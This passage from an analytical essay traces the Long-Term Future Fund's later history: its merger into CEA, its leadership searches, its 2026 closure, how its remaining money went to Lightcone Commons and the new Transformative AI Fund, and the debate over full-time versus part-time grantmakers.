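The lack of a permanent chair probably explains little of this fall in the acceptance rate. In the later period, the managers handled 825 applications and accepted 159. That is 75 applications handled a month, more than the fund received in an average month of 2022. So the managers were still getting through the work, although 153 of the 825 were desk rejections, which take much less time than a full evaluation. They accepted a smaller share mainly because money was short and the funding bar was higher.

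Some of the fund's weaknesses described in the advertisement eased without a new chair. Zhang joined EA Funds full-time, with a focus on the LTFF. The managers published much more about their reasoning, including descriptions of hypothetical grants that fell just short of the bar for funding. They also became stricter about grants for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because other organisations now funded and hired for it. But the fund was no more open about individual grants. Those with no public report made up about 10% of the money it paid out, close to the earlier 11%.

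The basic structure also stayed the same. Parikh had to chair the fund while running EA Funds, and the fund still relied on part-time managers. In the payout report, Zhang invited one of them, Lawrence Chan, to join full-time.

### The merger with CEA

Effective Ventures was winding down, so both EA Funds and CEA had to leave it. In April 2025 Parikh and colleagues announced that the two would leave as one organisation, with a target date of 1 July. They thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone, because raising money and making grants in several countries is legally and administratively hard, and CEA was already investing in the systems needed to do it. CEA wanted to bring more donors into effective altruism and make the movement less dependent on a single funder, and it could use its events and website to promote the four funds.

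Parikh and colleagues acknowledged that the merger would take up CEA's staff time when many of the same people were already working on CEA's exit from EV. They also acknowledged that it would concentrate decisions in one organisation, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get funding. They could not rule out that grantmakers employed by CEA would favour its interests. But they promised that donations to each fund would pay only for that fund's grants, and that EA Funds would not cover CEA's operating costs.

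Two years after Parikh argued for an independent EA Funds, it was joining a larger organisation that Open Philanthropy also supported. Parikh and colleagues did not expect this support to restrict their grants, but they had decided that stability was worth some loss of independence.

The merger first affected applicants by delaying their applications. EV and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and EA Funds warned that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May therefore faced a wait of at least 83 days before processing began, about twice the 42 days that the fund had once set as its limit for a decision.

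The two organisations merged on 1 July as planned, but inside EV, because their exit from it was running late. Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reported in early 2026 that the merged organisation was still part of EV. Four people had transferred from EA Funds to CEA. The LTFF and the funds for effective altruism infrastructure and global health were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could find them full-time leaders.

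In December 2025 Ryan Carey returned to the 2023 advertisement to ask for an update. Carey guessed from the website that the fund had decided against hiring a chair, and asked whether it had really granted only $750,000 in 2025. Ten months later the question had no visible reply.

The $750,000 figure is best treated as unconfirmed. EA Funds' public *Grants Database* can lag behind the fund's decisions. When Ricardo analysed it for an earlier post on the EA Forum, EA Funds asked for a delay so that it could update the records first. The database also omits grants that recipients wanted to keep private. Still, a low total would fit a year in which the fund stopped payments for two months and had no permanent leader.

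### A second search

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began by looking for someone to run all four funds. In its 2025 advertisement for a director of EA Funds, CEA wrote that EA Funds directed $10 million to $20 million a year and that it wanted a leader who could increase this more than tenfold. Loïc Watine took the job in January 2026. He had been chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, which studies ways to reduce poverty.

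After three months, Watine described the funds' problems in a post for EA Funds. Some applicants had waited too long for decisions, and the funds had done too little fundraising and communication. He expected to keep using part-time managers, whose expertise and contacts he valued. But he thought each fund needed a full-time leader to develop a strategy, win donors' trust and look for promising projects instead of waiting for applications. Bergal and Kagan had made much the same case in 2023.

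When the LTFF advertised for a head in 2026, the top of the pay range was about $77,000 a year lower than in 2023, counting the 10% pension contribution that came with both jobs. The difference would have mattered to an experienced alignment researcher in the Bay Area, though the 2026 job was remote.

The job had also changed. In 2023 the fund considered people management skills a bonus. In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted someone to recruit and manage a new team and choose the fund's scope and new name. CEA's staff would help with fundraising, communications and operations, which might have made the job more manageable than in 2023.

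The technical requirement was looser as well. CEA asked for strong familiarity with AI safety and was particularly interested in people with broad knowledge of the field, whereas the 2023 advertisement suggested three or more years of direct research. The trial shrank from three months to one or two days and came after two test tasks and several interviews. The shorter trial gave CEA less evidence of how someone would do the job, but it was much easier for candidates who were already employed.

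Lowe Lundin became the head of the new fund. He had led an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and run Meta Charity Funders, and before that worked on AI in venture capital and finance. His background differed from the one Zhang had hoped for in 2023, which was above all deep technical knowledge of alignment. Lundin did have grantmaking experience, which the earlier advertisement had listed only as desirable.

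### Closing the fund

On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced that the LTFF was closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh explained that the current managers had decided to step back, and that donors had trusted those managers in particular to spend their money. The fund's record mostly reflected the managers' judgement, so a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned.

The fund's name would probably have been dropped anyway. The merger announcement had raised the possibility of renaming any fund whose staff changed sharply, and by early 2026 CEA expected to relaunch the LTFF under another name. Accounts differ slightly on who decided to close the fund. Parikh presented it as the managers' choice, but EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* attributes it to EA Funds. Lundin's announcement describes an agreement between the managers and EA Funds.

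The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. This would have paid for more than seven months of grants at the pace of 2023–24, so the fund was no longer desperately short of money, as it had been in the summer of 2023. Parikh wanted to spend the balance without lowering the bar much, and the managers divided it in two:

- About $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the LTFF's managers deciding on the grants. Most of this would pass through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka.
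- About $0.9 million would go to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), the new fund under Lundin, to pay for its first grants.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $90,000 project, a funder giving away $10 million would pay $60,000, and one giving away $5 million would pay $30,000. The LTFF's managers could therefore go on choosing grants without CEA having to process each one. The platform's first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, from funders including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

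Habryka was a manager of the LTFF and the founder of the platform that would receive most of its remaining money. The platform waived its fees, normally 5% in total, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but considered fees a smaller concern than personal ties, since in such a small field grantmakers would often be friends or former colleagues of the people they funded. The commenter thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can expected the LTFF's managers to allocate the final balance in late 2026.

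TAIF opened the same day with a narrower purpose. It would fund AI safety and governance, plus a small amount of work on subjects such as digital sentience, but would fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only if it involved AI. This settled one of the questions that had divided the LTFF's managers in 2023. Most grants would be between $10,000 and $150,000, and applications would stay open all year.

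Lundin argued for the new fund on the grounds that AI wealth would soon bring far more philanthropic money into the field than its organisations could use. New organisations often start with small grants, which many large funders do not make. So TAIF would fund many early attempts and accept that most would achieve little. The seed money would pay for only roughly two dozen grants at the LTFF's average of about $38,000, and EA Funds hoped to raise several times more.

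### The dispute over full-time grantmaking

Parikh had helped write the 2023 advertisement for a full-time chair, but by 2026 thought that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop the judgement the field most needed. Other people were calling for more grantmakers to handle the expected influx of money. Parikh did not believe that evaluators' hours were the main bottleneck, and thought it mattered more for someone to notice important ideas that others had underrated and act on them quickly.

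Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any one area deeply, so they struggle to be confident enough to back a promising but unfashionable idea. Their commitments to the people around them also make it hard to change direction. The LTFF had tried to avoid these problems by relying on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

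An example in the 2024 payout report supports part of this. The fund had given Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. Zhang, who had recently gone full-time, thought this work and similar research at the AI company Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable. Zhang found the objection plausible but admitted lacking the technical expertise to settle it. Zhang's background is a likelier reason for this gap than the move to full-time work, but the example shows why the fund wanted active researchers among its managers.

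The LTFF also relied on individual managers' conviction when it voted. One manager strongly supported a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for AI safety. Two others examined the grant in detail and were unconvinced that it met the fund's bar, but it passed. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it thought such projects were more likely to be great successes than projects everybody mildly liked. This rule works only if managers know enough to recognize promising projects.

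Parikh's and Watine's positions overlapped. Parikh agreed that grantmaking within CEA benefited greatly from dedicated staff, especially for the many small grants the LTFF specialised in, and Watine wanted to keep part-time experts. The 2023 plan for a full-time chair leading part-time specialists would have addressed much of what both of them said, but the LTFF never got to try it.

Parikh's other reasons for leaving had little to do with full-time work. The managers had projects that seemed more valuable than choosing grants, such as Habryka's new platform. AI safety also had far more funders than in 2017, so leaving would do less damage. And many of the grants that most excited Parikh carried legal or reputational risks for CEA because they went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. These grants also took a disproportionate amount of time.

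Parikh called this last problem a matter of preference and did not think TAIF would inherit it. That seems optimistic, because TAIF belongs to the same organisation and will also fund individuals and policy work, so it will face many of the same risks. CEA was working on better processes for such grants, and whether TAIF avoids the problem depends largely on whether those processes work.

EA Funds based its case for full-time leaders mainly on the rapid growth of the Animal Welfare Fund under Karolina Sarek. That fund raised almost as much in 2025 as in the previous three years combined, published a three-year strategy, and began to seek out projects. The LTFF had no agreed strategy, so the Animal Welfare Fund's progress is some evidence that a full-time chair would have helped the LTFF with more than fundraising.

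But the comparison can't isolate the effect of Sarek's working hours. Sarek also hired a strong team, the fund joined CEA halfway through the year, and donors to animal charities may have had more to give. The three funds without full-time heads stayed in maintenance mode, which fits Watine's argument, but they worked in different fields and had different donors. The amount raised also doesn't show whether the fund chose better grants, which was Parikh's main concern, and Parikh had no direct evidence on that either. A fair test would compare the results of similar grants chosen by full-time and part-time managers, and neither side offered one. More fundraising would also have done little for the LTFF in its last months, when it had money left over and its managers wanted to do other things.

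TAIF may eventually provide better evidence. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. At its launch, it declined to promise response times, saying the first few months would be slower, and planned to publish figures in a later report. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can counts the LTFF managers' decision to give TAIF some of their remaining money as a good sign. But it did not transfer its recommendation of the LTFF to TAIF, which has a different team, and judged it too early to say what full-time leadership would mean for the fund. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate TAIF in early 2027, once there are enough grants to review.
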